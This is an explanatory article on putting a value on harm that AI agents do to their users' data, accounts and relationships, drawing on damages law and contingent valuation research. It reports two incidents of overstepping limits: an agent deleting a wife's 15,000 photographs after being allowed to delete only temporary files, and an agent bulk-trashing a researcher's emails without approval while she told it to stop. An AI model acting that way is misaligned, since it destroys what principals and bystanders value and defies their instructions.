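# Putting a value on damage an AI agent does to its user's reputation, relationships, accounts and personal data

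## What has to be counted, and the basic measures

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as reading and sending email, moving files, filling in forms, buying things and posting online. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Losses from some of an agent's mistakes are easy to calculate. If an agent pays an invoice twice, the loss is the amount of the invoice. But principals also give agents access to things that have no price, and agents can damage those too. Most methods for valuing such losses come from environmental economics, public policy and the law of damages, where people have long had to value things like clean rivers and lost keepsakes.

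A non-market asset is something of value to its holder that people do not buy and sell. Four kinds matter here, and an agent can damage each of them in an ordinary working day:

- Reputation: the agent emails an unfinished price list, full of errors, to every customer of a small firm.
- Relationships: a friend writes about her father's death, and the agent replies with a link for booking a meeting.
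- Accounts: the agent sends requests so fast that a platform takes it for a spammer and suspends the principal's twelve-year-old account.
- Personal data: the agent empties a folder that held the only copies of a family's photographs, or attaches a medical letter to the wrong email thread.

Personal data has two examples because an agent can either delete it, leaving the principal without it, or leak it to other people.

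### Why a price normally settles a loss

Suppose an agent books a courier to collect the wrong box, and the user's laptop goes to a recycler. If similar used laptops sell for 600, whoever is responsible pays 600 and the matter is more or less closed. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co* (1979), a case about lost home movies, the Washington Supreme Court reasoned that if destroyed property had a market value, the owner can presumably buy its equivalent.

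*The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) shows how market prices limit what a thing can be worth to its owner. It must be worth at least what a buyer would pay, or she would already have sold it, and at most the price of something she considers just as good, because she could buy that instead. Her tastes and wealth can affect the value only when these two prices differ. In the paper's example, a woman inherits a diamond brooch that she could sell for $200 and replace for $500. She probably values it at somewhere between the two, so if it were stolen and an insurer paid her $500, she would keep the money rather than buy another.

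The range of possible values is very wide for family snapshots, which are among the goods that Cook and Graham call irreplaceable. Hardly anyone else would pay for them, so the lower limit is close to zero, and no shop sells an equivalent, so there is no upper limit. That leaves only the owner's personal valuation, which can change with her wealth.

Market prices are little help in valuing damage to any of the four assets. A friendship cannot be sold. A reputation can sometimes be sold with a business, but not on its own. Many platforms forbid the sale of accounts, and a stranger would have little use for twelve years of somebody else's correspondence anyway. Companies do trade in personal data, but the price depends on what a record is worth to an advertiser or a lender, which has no obvious connection with how much exposure harms the person it describes.

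### Steering, compensation and scoring

A damage figure expresses a loss in money or on a scale. A rough figure is often better than none. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) warned its analysts in *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* that effects nobody quantifies effectively get a weight of zero in the total, and that zero is usually a poor estimate. An agent may make the same error if it counts the minutes a task saves but puts no number on the damage to a friendship.

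People want damage figures for three purposes: steering the agent before it acts, compensating the principal after the damage, and scoring agents in tests. Steering deals with losses that may never occur, so it needs a probability as well as a value. Compensation concerns one principal and a loss that has already happened. Scoring has to treat many agents alike, often in simulated tasks where no one has lost anything, and its figure may be a severity category rather than an amount of money.

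The steering rule combines the two:

act only if B > p × L

Here B is the expected benefit of the action to the principal, p is the probability that the action causes the loss, and L is the value of the loss. The product p × L is an expected value, calculated as in the EPA glossary by multiplying each possible outcome by its likelihood and adding the results. If an action could cause several losses, the agent calculates p × L for each and compares B with the sum.

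Suppose an agent clearing out a principal's cloud storage could save 25 in fees by deleting a large folder of what look like duplicates. The agent estimates a 1 in 100 chance that the folder holds the only copies of the family photographs. Under the rule, it should delete the folder only if the loss of the photographs is valued at less than 25 ÷ 0.01, or 2,500. Otherwise, it should leave the folder alone or do something safer, such as asking the principal. The decision therefore depends on L, the value placed on the loss, which varies with how the question is asked.

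### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists value a loss by finding the sum of money that matters just as much to the person, and they measure that sum in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most the person would pay to avoid the loss. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least they would take to bear it.

To state them exactly, let u be the person's utility, a number that is higher the better off she is by her own lights. It depends on her income, y, and on whether she still has the asset. Then WTP and WTA are the sums that make these equations true:

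u(y − WTP, asset kept) = u(y, asset lost)

u(y + WTA, asset lost) = u(y, asset kept)

On the left side of the WTP equation, she has paid and still has her photographs. On the right side, she has her full income but no photographs. WTP is the payment that makes her indifferent between the two. In the WTA equation, she has lost the photographs and received just enough money to leave her as well off as if nothing had happened. EPA describes the difference between WTP and WTA as one of reference levels. For a loss, the baseline for WTP is life without the asset, and the baseline for WTA is life with it. The choice of baseline implies a view about rights, because asking what someone would pay to keep a thing treats it as not yet fully hers.

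An example with numbers shows how far apart the two can be. Let

u = ln(y) + v

where ln is the natural logarithm and v is what the asset adds to utility while the person has it; once it is gone, that term is zero. The logarithm builds in the ordinary assumption that an extra 100 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Putting this u into the two equations and solving gives

WTP = y(1 − e^(−v))

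WTA = y(e^v − 1)

Suppose a person earns 3,000 a month and that month's income is all the money she can draw on. An asset with v = 0.05 is then worth about as much to her as a 5 per cent rise in income, and an asset with v = 1 is worth as much as multiplying her income by 2.7.

| v | WTP | WTA | WTA ÷ WTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 146 | 154 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 1,180 | 1,946 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1,896 | 5,155 | 2.72 |
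| 3 | 2,851 | 57,257 | 20.1 |

The choice of measure hardly matters for the small loss but matters a great deal for the large ones, even though the person in the example has one set of preferences and makes no mistakes. Her WTP is limited by her income, so it can approach 3,000 but never reach it, and each further unit she gives up hurts more than the one before. Her WTA has no upper limit, and each further unit she receives does her less good, so it takes more and more of them to make up for the loss.

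Cook and Graham, who call WTP "ransom" and WTA "compensation", proved that wealth accounts for all of this difference. A person's WTA equals the WTP she would have if she were richer by that WTA. If the income in the table rises from 3,000 to 8,155, for example, WTP at v = 1 becomes 5,155, which is the WTA at an income of 3,000.

Economists therefore expect the two measures to be close when the value is small relative to the household's wealth and substitutes are available, two conditions that EPA sets out. Losing a music-streaming account for a week meets both conditions, but losing the only photographs of a dead parent may not meet either. The gaps found among real people are often wider than standard theory can explain, as Hammitt (2015) notes in *Implications of the WTP–WTA Disparity for Benefit–Cost Analysis*.

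### Which measure goes with which use

In the storage folder example, deletion made sense only if L was below 2,500. With v = 1, L is 1,896 when measured by WTP and 5,155 when measured by WTA, so the agent deletes if it uses WTP but not if it uses WTA.

The agent is dealing with a 1 per cent chance of loss, but both figures value a certain loss, so neither is quite right for steering it. Cook and Graham showed that the correct value for reducing a risk lies between the two figures, provided that people can also arrange payments that depend on whether the loss happens, as insurance does. In the example, the person would pay 29.85 to remove a 1 per cent risk to her photographs and would want 30.15 to take one on. Dividing by 0.01 gives 2,985 and 3,015, so the value to use for L is about 3,000 and the agent should leave the folder alone. The two amounts are now close because sums of around 30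 are small relative to her income.

Governments already rely on this distinction when they value safety. *The Green Book 2026*, the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, gives a standard figure for a prevented death but warns that this is not the value of a life. The figure puts a price on a small change in someone's risk of dying, and the manual rules out using it for emergencies and rescues. Similarly, a figure that suits an agent taking thousands of slightly risky actions may be quite wrong for a user whose photographs have already been lost.

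WTA looks like the natural measure for that principal, since by definition it is the sum that leaves her as well off as before. But Cook and Graham found that a rational person would typically not fully insure something irreplaceable, even if the premium exactly matched the risk. In the example she would buy no cover at all. Losing the photographs makes her sadder but doesn't change her income, and an extra 100 does her no more good after the loss than before it, so she has no reason to move money from the months when she has the photographs to the month when she loses them. Cook and Graham concluded that full compensation for death or injury is inefficient because the settlements are too high. If an agent's provider promised to pay full WTA for every lost photograph and covered the cost through its subscription price, principals would be buying insurance that, by this reasoning, they would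 not choose for themselves. This argument is about efficiency, so it will not be decisive for someone who thinks that whoever destroys a thing owes its owner full repair.

### Ways of finding a figure, and what it may cover

The equations define WTP and WTA, but nobody can observe a utility function, so the figures have to come from somewhere else.

Replacement cost is the cost of restoring or rebuilding what was lost. For a deleted contact list, that might be a data-recovery firm's fee, or the hours the principal spends collecting the addresses again.

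A revealed preference is a value inferred from choices with real consequences. Someone who pays 3 a month for a service she uses only to back up her files shows that protecting them is worth at least 3 a month to her. *The Green Book 2026* gives the example of analysts estimating the value of green space by comparing house prices in areas with more and less of it.

A stated preference is a value obtained by asking people about a hypothetical choice. For example, a survey might ask email users how much they would pay to avoid a month-long suspension of their account.

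However the figure is obtained, it helps to know which parts of the asset's value it includes. Use value comes from using the thing, as when a principal searches her mailbox every morning. Option value is what she would pay to keep something available in case she needs it. She may never open the correspondence from a job she left eight years ago, but still want it there in case of a dispute over her pension. Non-use value does not depend on her using the thing, and the EPA glossary lists several forms of it. Bequest value is the value she places on leaving something to later generations, such as scanned letters for her grandchildren. Existence value comes from knowing that something is there. She might never replay a dead friend's voice messages and still be distressed to learn that an agent had deleted them to save space. She might also value other people's enjoyment of something, such as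 a collection of recipes that she no longer cooks from but keeps online because strangers do.

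## Deleted family photographs: replacement cost and value to the owner

In February 2026 the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for reading and editing files on a user's computer, to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, and he agreed. It then deleted a folder of photographs his wife had taken of their children, friends' weddings and family trips over 15 years. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number of photographs at more than 15,000.

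Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC*, quotes the agent's admission from Davidov's screenshot: its script had run a delete command on what should have been an empty folder but was the existing photo directory. Files deleted this way do not go to the computer's trash. Apple's online storage service, iCloud, had already synchronised the new set of files, which lacked the photographs. Nobody had set up Apple's backup program on his wife's computer, and disk-recovery software found nothing. Davidov then rang Apple, whose staff pointed him to an iCloud feature that keeps removed files for 30 days, and the photographs began to come back. This account rests on Davidov's own posts. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* dates the deletion to 7 February and treats the account as an allegation.

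### The damage before and after recovery

The photographs were recoverable all along, but until he rang Apple Davidov did not know that. A damage figure for that period needs a probability. Let L be the value of losing the photographs for good, q the chance of getting them back, and c the cost of trying. Then

expected damage = (1 − q) × L + c

Suppose L is 5,000 and the recovery attempts take six hours, worth 25 an hour, so c is 150. After the disk software failed, a well-informed friend might have put the chance of recovery at 40 per cent. The expected damage was then 0.6 × 5,000 + 150, or 3,150. The damage fell to 150 once the files were back, and would have been 5,150 if Apple had kept no copy.

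For compensation, the figure after recovery is the right starting point, though it leaves out the fright Davidov had before he got the files back. He wrote that he nearly had a heart attack. For scoring, 150 is too low, because the agent had treated the folder as empty and wasn't relying on Apple's 30-day rule. A test that counted only the final loss would credit the agent for luck. For steering, it matters that an agent can often raise q itself, by copying a folder before reorganising it or by moving files to the trash instead of erasing them.

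The agent's immediate admission also had value because it gave the family the full 30 days to try to recover the photographs. If the agent had kept quiet, and the family was equally likely to open the folder next on any of the following 180 days, the chance of noticing in time would have been one in six. Even if recovery always works within the 30 days, the expected loss would have been five-sixths of 5,000, or about 4,170.

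Davidov was the agent's principal, but his wife took the photographs, so L should be the value she places on them. An agent on a shared computer can easily destroy things that matter most to someone who never gave it an instruction.

### Lost film in court

The 5,000 in this example is invented. If Apple had kept no copy, anyone compensating the family would have needed a real figure. American judges have had to set such figures for film and paper prints.

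The order in which the Washington courts look for it comes from a case about a private railway carriage. Steam from a broken pipe ruined the carriage while railway companies were handling it, and a jury awarded the owner $56,000. Judge Cochran (1966), in *McCurdy v. Union Pacific Railroad*, sent the case back for a new trial on damages, partly because the trial judge had not told the jury to consider market value first. His opinion set out three steps, and he named family photographs among the things that generally have no market value. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co*, the home-movie case, the Washington Supreme Court restated the steps and added a restriction to the last:

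1. If the property has a market value, the owner receives that.
2. If it has no market value but someone can replace or reproduce it, the owner receives the cost of doing so.
3. If neither is possible, the owner receives its value to the owner, leaving out any "sentimental" value.

The Mieskes had filmed their wedding, their holidays, their son's baseball games and relatives who had since died. Mrs Mieske took 32 reels of this film to a Bartell shop to have them joined onto four larger ones. She told the manager, "Don't lose these. They are my life." Bartell sent the film to another company, GAF, whose laboratory lost it overnight, probably by throwing it out with the rubbish.

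A clause on the receipt limited Bartell's responsibility to the retail cost of film unless the parties agreed otherwise in writing, which allowed a customer to declare a higher value in advance. Mrs Mieske had never read the clause, and the manager was unsure what it meant. Bartell and GAF showed that such clauses were normal among film processors, but not that ordinary customers knew about them. The trial judge found the clause unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, and the Supreme Court let that finding stand.

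The companies argued for step 2, replacement cost, saying that film is replaceable and so they owed the price of new film. The court answered that money for 32 rolls of blank film would hardly replace the images recorded over the years. It moved to step 3, value to the owner, and upheld the jury's award of $7,500.

The court read the ban on sentimental value narrowly. In the broad dictionary sense, "sentimental" covers anything governed by feeling, which might include nearly everything the Mieskes had lost. But if the law excluded all of that, nobody could recover damages for the death of a spouse or child. The court therefore took the exclusion to cover only feeling indulged "to an unwarranted extent" or "mawkishly emotional", so ordinary attachment to film of one's own wedding could count towards damages.

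Neither the court nor the jury instructions gave a method for converting that attachment into dollars. The trial judge told the jurors to consider the cost of film and processing, along with anything else that would fairly compensate the owners, and said that the law had no fixed standard. Their award comes to about $234 a reel, and nothing in the opinion shows why $50 or $1,000 would have been wrong.

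Seventeen years later the Alaska Supreme Court also used the phrase "value to the owner", but limited it to actual monetary loss. Anchorage police had seized Steven Landers' belongings in a drugs case, including family photographs and videotapes of events in his life, and later disposed of them without telling him. A jury instructed to use market value awarded him $1 for the photographs and $25 for five tapes. In *Landers v. Municipality of Anchorage*, Justice Rabinowitz (1996) held that market value was the wrong standard and ordered a new trial on the amount. Landers could recover the cost of buying and developing film for the photographs, and the cost of blank tapes for the videotapes. Rabinowitz excluded sentimental value because he did not want damages to depend on things that are difficult to measure.

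The Washington court had faced the same difficulty and reached the opposite conclusion, that a loss is not smaller because it is hard to measure. The two rulings would differ even more if applied to digital photographs. Taking another picture costs almost nothing and memory cards are cheap, so the Davidovs' 15,000 photographs would have been worth very little under the Alaska rule.

Most American courts exclude sentimental value, but their awards are not always tiny. In *Edmonds v. United States* (2008), the FBI had dismissed a translator and kept three photographs of her late father from her desk. She valued them at $150,000 in total, and the government offered $5 each. Judge Collyer treated *Mieske* as a minority approach and said that she would compensate "special value" but not sentiment. She awarded $2,500 each for two photographs that showed the father at turning points in his school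 years. The translator had more than 130 other pictures of him but knew of none from that time. She had begun trying to get the photographs back on the day she lost her job, and had hired lawyers to help. The judge awarded $5 for the third photograph, taken at the translator's wedding, because the translator still had the negatives.

It is hard to see what "special value" means here if it excludes sentiment. But the judge had evidence of whether other copies existed, what the pictures showed and how hard the owner had tried to recover them, none of which depended on the owner naming a price. A user whose agent has deleted something could produce the same kinds of evidence.

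The $2,500 would not apply to every photograph in a collection. Multiplied by 15,000 photographs, it gives $37.5 million, which is not a credible estimate of the Davidovs' loss. Many pictures in a family folder are near-duplicates, and losing one matters little while the others survive. Because each photograph's value depends on which others are left, multiplying the number of deleted files by a fixed amount gives a misleading damage figure.

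Courts have a reasonable purpose in excluding sentimental value, since owners have every incentive to exaggerate a feeling that no one can check. Willingness to pay and willingness to accept, by contrast, include anything that matters to the owner, for any reason. Using the legal exclusion to steer an agent would do real harm, because if the agent clearing out cloud storage in the earlier example valued the family photographs at the cost of a memory card, it would delete the folder.

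The law may change. The Alaska ruling and *Edmonds* both relied on the second Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law on civil wrongs that courts often follow. In May 2026 the American Law Institute, which produces the Restatements, approved the remedies volume of the next one, *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2026). That volume covers both property damage and emotional distress.

### When replacement cost is a sound measure

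Economists have their own test for step 2. It came out of a dispute over wetlands, which clean water naturally. In 1974 Gosselink, Odum and Pope valued that service at what it would cost to treat the same waste in a sewage plant. Shabman and Batie objected in 1978 that such a cost is a valid measure of value only under three conditions, as Sundberg (2004), in *Replacement costs as economic values of environmental change*, explains. Applied to something an agent has deleted, they are:

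- The substitute is equivalent in quality and amount to what the owner lost.
- It is the cheapest way of getting that equivalent.
- The owner would actually pay for it.

When all three conditions hold, the owner can restore her position by buying the substitute, so her loss is its price, even if she would have paid far more. If the substitute is inferior, its price leaves out the value of whatever it lacks. If a cheaper equivalent exists, the figure includes money she didn't need to spend. If she would not buy the substitute, what she lost was worth less to her than the replacement cost.

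Sundberg checked 15 studies, mostly on soil, forests, wetlands and water, and none fully met all three conditions. She rated a condition as "completely" met only four times, each time relying on an assumption. Most of the studies did not discuss whether their substitute was the cheapest.

The railway carriage shows a problem with the third condition. Its owner had paid $2,500 for it, and repairs would have cost $36,226. Judge Ott, who disagreed with part of the *McCurdy* ruling, argued that a carriage should count as destroyed if repairs would cost almost 15 times its value, and that damages should be limited to its market value. The owner put its value at $20,000 to $22,000, still well below the cost of repairs.

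Suppose an agent deletes a list of 400 contacts. The user can find the addresses again in old emails, and a rebuilt entry is as good as the original, so the first condition holds. If her phone still has a copy of the list, she loses only the ten minutes it takes to restore it. If it doesn't, rebuilding all 400 entries at three minutes each takes 20 hours, which costs 500 at 25 an hour. But she may rebuild only the 60 entries for people she still writes to, which costs 75. By leaving out the other 340, she shows that each is worth less to her than the 1.25 it would cost to rebuild. Her loss is therefore at least 75 and less than 500, and a bill for the full 20 hours would be too high.

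Later the same month, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost control of an agent called OpenClaw, which deleted her emails. She had asked it to suggest what to delete or archive and to do nothing until she approved, according to the Hindustan Times article *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its work to fit the amount of text its model can handle. The compaction dropped her instruction. Screenshots in Futurism show the agent planning to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list, while she told it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

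According to Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, the researcher Kate Crawford later told a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. The agent itself said it had "bulk-trashed and archived" hundreds of emails. The difference greatly affects the damage figure, because people can usually move mail back from an archive or a trash folder. Most of the loss is therefore probably the time spent sorting it out. Checking 600 messages at ten seconds each would take Yue 100 minutes, or about 42 at the same hourly rate. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* classes the harm as economic or property damage, which fits this loss better than it would fit the loss of the Davidovs' photographs.

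A permanently erased inbox would be harder to value. Most of the messages still exist in other people's mailboxes, so the owner could ask for copies. That might take weeks, and hardly anyone would do it for old newsletters and delivery notices, so the full cost of recovering them would be far more than they are worth to the owner. Recovery cost could also be far too low a value for the last emails from a parent who has died, because there may be no one left to ask for copies.

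If a cousin has the same photograph at the same quality, all three conditions can hold, and the loss is the few minutes it takes to ask for a copy. The $5 for Edmonds's wedding picture follows the same logic. Without another copy, the first condition fails, and replacement cost can be too low or too high. The price of blank film or an empty memory card is too low because neither contains the images. Hiring a photographer and restaging a birthday with the whole family might cost perhaps $2,000. That would be too high for most birthday snapshots, and the child who was four in the original might now be nineteen. The UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific, ESCAP, warns that replacement cost overestimates value when there is no reasonable replacement. For photographs, that is true only if the estimate is based on an elaborate substitute, such as the restaged birthday.

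### Deciding what counts as the same thing

A replacement estimate can vary widely with how the lost object is described, even if every price is correct. In *Mieske*, the companies described the loss as film, while the owners described it as their recorded memories. In another American case, the government wanted to take three summer camps from a church body and offered their market value of $485,400. The owner asked for about $5.8 million, roughly twelve times as much, to build "functionally equivalent" camps elsewhere. The dispute went to the U.S. Supreme Court.

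Sundberg found the same problem with Swedish trout streams. Releasing hatchery fish looked like the cheapest replacement because it cost less than repairing the streams where trout breed, but it replaced only the number of fish and did not restore the habitat. The estimate therefore depends on whether the fish or the habitat is to be replaced, and people will choose whichever gives the figure they want.

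Suppose a recovery service returns all 15,000 photographs at full quality but without their dates, captions or albums. The provider could say that the family has lost nothing, while the owner could say that she has lost an ordered record of her children growing up. Putting the photographs back in order at ten seconds each would take almost 42 hours, worth about 1,040 at 25 an hour. That figure is sound only if she would really spend the 42 hours. If she would sort only the weddings and first birthdays, it is too high, for the same reason that a bill for all 400 contacts was.

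## The Exxon Valdez survey: asking people what a loss is worth

The jurors in *Mieske* had no method for pricing home movies. Economists often value such losses by asking people. In contingent valuation, researchers describe a loss to a sample of people and ask how much they would pay to prevent it or, less often, how much they would accept to put up with it. The method is called "contingent" because the answers depend on the scenario the researchers describe.

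The method's most contested use followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In March 1989 the tanker hit a reef off Alaska and released 11 million gallons of crude oil into Prince William Sound. Economists could estimate the losses to fishing crews and tourists from how they changed their plans. But many Americans who never expected to visit the Sound also cared about it. They lost what economists call non-use value, which doesn't show up in what people buy or where they travel. The State of Alaska was preparing to sue, so it paid researchers to measure this loss with a survey.

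### The vote on escort ships

In the survey described in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003), interviewers visited 1,043 people at home across the United States and spent about 40 minutes with each, almost half of it on explanation. They used maps and photographs to show where the oil had gone. They said that the spill had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, that no bird species faced extinction, and that numbers should recover within three to five years. The researchers left out pictures of oiled birds to avoid pushing the answers up.

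The interviewer then described a plan to prevent a second spill. For ten years, two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound. Oil companies would pay a special tax towards this, and each household would pay a one-time tax. The interviewer mentioned some reasons for voting against the plan, such as having more important things to spend the money on, and asked how the person would vote if it cost their household a particular amount. The researchers had randomly assigned each home one of four amounts.

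| One-time tax | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

A yes at $30 means the plan is worth at least $30 to that person. Everyone then answered a second question, which named a higher tax after a yes and a lower one otherwise. Someone who accepted $30 but refused $60 has a WTP between those amounts. Carson and colleagues used these ranges to estimate the share of people in each band. The last column below multiplies each share by the lowest amount in its band.

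| WTP | Share of people | Share × bottom of band |
|---|---|---|
| $0–5 | 28.6% | $0 |
| $5–10 | 2.9% | $0.15 |
| $10–30 | 15.0% | $1.50 |
| $30–60 | 15.7% | $4.71 |
| $60–120 | 15.7% | $9.42 |
| $120–250 | 13.2% | $15.84 |
| over $250 | 8.8% | $22.00 |

The column adds up to about $53.60, so the average household would pay at least that much. About two-fifths of that sum comes from the 9 per cent of households willing to pay the most.

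The researchers based their headline figure on the median, the amount that half of households would pay and half would not, rather than on the average of $53.60. They fitted a smooth curve to the answers, which gave a median of $30.30. Multiplying that by the country's 90,838,000 English-speaking households gives $2.8 billion. The average would have given $4.87 billion, and an average of $79.20 from a more flexible curve would have given $7.19 billion.

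These totals differ because multiplying the median by the number of people doesn't give the total they would pay. If three people would pay $0, $10 and $200, they would pay $210 between them, but three times the median is only $30. Carson and colleagues knew this and presented the $2.8 billion as a lower bound. The median also has the advantage of hardly depending on which curve the analyst fits. Still, the same votes can produce a figure of $2.8 billion or $7.2 billion, and a polluter would prefer the lower one.

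Measuring willingness to pay also lowered the total. Since the public already had a right to an unpolluted Sound, the proper measure was willingness to accept compensation. But people find it hard to believe they could sell their share of a coastline, so the researchers asked what they would pay.

Exxon settled the state and federal claims for $1 billion, after spending more than $2 billion on its response to the spill and on restoration. The settlement is close to the survey's figure but does not confirm it, because Exxon had seen the survey's results before it settled. Carson (2012) reports this in *Contingent Valuation*, his later defence of the method, and contrasts the survey total with an estimate of only $4 million for lost recreation in the Sound. Nearly all of the damage figure therefore comes from what people said in interviews.

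### What makes a survey reliable enough

Exxon had sponsored research of its own, which concluded that the method was unreliable. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write rules for valuing oil-spill damage, asked six social scientists for advice. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, recommended random sampling, interviews in person and a yes-or-no vote on a plan with a stated cost. Interviewers should remind people of undamaged alternatives just before the vote. Where researchers could not tell which of two designs was better, they should choose the one likely to give a lower WTP. The panel would call a survey's findings unreliable if it had any of these faults:

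- Many people declined to take part or to answer the valuation question.
- The answers did not respond adequately to the scale of the damage.
- People did not understand the task.
- They did not believe that the environment would fully recover.
- Nobody followed up the votes, or people did not explain them by the plan's cost or value.

The panel thought that a survey without these faults could provide a starting point for arguments in court, though not the final amount.

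After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 released an estimated 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico, government economists spent more than three years preparing a survey about it. Interviewers asked 3,656 people to vote on a one-time tax of $15, $65, $135, $265 or $435 to prevent a similar spill. Some heard only about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. Others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles. Support fell as the tax rose, and at every tax level it was higher among people who heard the longer list of injuries.

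The economists estimated that the average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the shorter list of injuries and $153 to prevent the longer one. Multiplying $153 by 112.6 million households gave $17.2 billion. Roughly four-fifths of that total comes from the 28 per cent of people who said they would pay $435, so it depends heavily on whether they meant it. The response rate was only 48 per cent, compared with 75 per cent in the Exxon survey. BP settled for $20.8 billion, of which $8.8 billion was for natural resources.

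### Birds, lakes and the size of the loss

In the best-known experiment against contingent valuation, Desvousges and colleagues asked people in a shopping mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average answer was about the same for 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds. Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region. This tendency to value a thing on its own about as much as something much larger that contains it is called embedding.

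People can reasonably care less about the hundred-thousandth bird than about the first, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to see how consistent people could put a substantial value on 2,000 birds and none on the next 198,000. Kahneman and Knetsch suspected that people have a rough sum in mind for good causes of a certain kind and offer it regardless of the details. On this view, an answer of $30 expresses an attitude, such as "oil spills are terrible", rather than a price for anything in particular.

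Carson blames the bird result on the questionnaire, which described the three numbers of birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population, so the losses sounded alike. When Hanemann repeated the survey in the same mall using losses of 1 and 10 per cent of the population, people were willing to pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss. Carson also found 30 comparisons in which the answers did respond to scale. These show that surveys can avoid insensitivity to scale, but since they include only successes, they do not show how often surveys fail.

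It is harder to say how much the answers should rise with the amount of damage. In the Gulf survey, adding dolphins, corals and turtles to the list raised the average by $17, or about an eighth. That increase might seem sensible to someone who thinks mostly about oil on beaches, but too small to someone who loves dolphins. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues were still arguing with the method's critics about the panel's standard in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016), more than twenty years after the panel's report.

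Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, subtitled "From Dubious to Hopeless", favours a stricter test. If A and B are two things worth protecting, then a consistent person's answers must satisfy

WTP(A and B) = WTP(A) + WTP(B, once A is safe and paid for)

He imagines asking one group to value the protection of Prince William Sound. A second group is told that Prince William Sound is already safe and values an invented Prince Andrew Sound, and a third group values both together. He predicts, without testing it, that all three groups would give much the same answer, so the two separate values would add up to far more than the value of both together. Carson replies that students in a 1997 study failed the same test with coffee and pizza. If so, the inconsistency is not limited to surveys about nature, but the surveys' figures may still be inaccurate.

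### Saying and paying

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they pay when the money is real. Murphy and colleagues compared the two across many experiments and found a median ratio of 1.35, so a typical group that said it would pay $135 would have paid $100. A few very large gaps pulled the mean ratio higher. In a study of two Montana rivers that the NOAA panel described, more people offered to donate when the donation was hypothetical, but the amounts they offered were similar to those other people actually gave. Much of the exaggeration came from people who said they would donate but would have given nothing.

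Carson and three co-authors compared survey figures with revealed preferences, which economists infer from behaviour such as how far people travel to a fishing spot. Across 616 comparisons, the survey figure was on average 0.89 times the inferred one, so they found no overstatement. This does not contradict the ratio of 1.35, which came from comparing surveys with payments in an experiment. Comparisons with behaviour cannot check a pure non-use value, which is what Alaska wanted to measure. Carson adds that published ratios tend to be either close to one or very large, and that both camps can pick the results they like.

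Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story* summarises work by Penn, an economist at Louisiana State University, on ways researchers have tried to close the gap. Telling people beforehand not to exaggerate cut it by 41 per cent, stressing that their answers mattered cut it by 95 per cent, and asking how certain they were cut it by 99 per cent.

Recent work gives the method qualified support. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites studies in which carefully designed questions predicted people's later choices, but still describes systematic bias as a concern. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, warns that hypothetical and real answers can match on average but shift by different amounts when an experimenter changes something. An agent comparing two ways of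 sending a message would need to know how much real answers shift between them, so matching averages would not be enough.

Answers that pass consistency checks are coherent but not necessarily correct, as *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) points out when it applies the economists' tests to language models. The Exxon answers passed several of these tests. Support fell as the tax rose, richer people were willing to pay more, and a national survey two years later gave almost identical results. But the repeat survey shows only that the average was stable, not whether any one person would have given the same answer twice, which is what matters when an agent has a single principal to ask.

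### Hausman against Carson

Hausman had edited the volume of research that Exxon sponsored, and Carson had led the survey for Alaska. Hausman argues that decades of research have not fixed hypothetical bias, embedding or the gap between WTP and WTA. He thinks respondents often have no settled preferences and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". In his view, "no number" is better than a number from contingent valuation, and the surveys should have zero weight in public decisions.

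The gap between WTP and WTA is the weakest part of this case, because people can consistently give different figures for the two when a loss is large, as in the earlier example of the photographs. Carson makes the same point and cites a review that found gaps of about the same size in surveys and in experiments with real transactions.

The charge that people express attitudes is harder to answer. About 18 per cent of those in the Exxon survey volunteered that the oil companies should pay for the plan, and they were willing to pay much less than similar people who did not say this. When Carson and colleagues removed the effect of these protests, the median rose from $30 to $37, so some of the votes evidently reflected blame as well as the value of the coast. People were also willing to pay more if they expected a second spill to be much worse than the first, and less if they doubted that the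 escort ships would work. Correcting for both beliefs as well as the protests raised the median to $48.

Carson's main reply is that without a survey, the loss is usually valued at zero, much as EPA warned about effects that nobody quantifies. Hausman denies this, and would let experts work out the cost of restoring the habitat or leave the matter to elected politicians. Carson objects that restoring habitat has no direct connection with what the public lost and that, taken to an extreme, this approach would let someone destroy the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and make up for them with prairie in Nebraska. The OECD calls Hausman's preference for experts controversial. Whitehead (2013), introducing a reply to Hausman, said the reply was meant to show that the debate was still open, not that the method's defenders had won.

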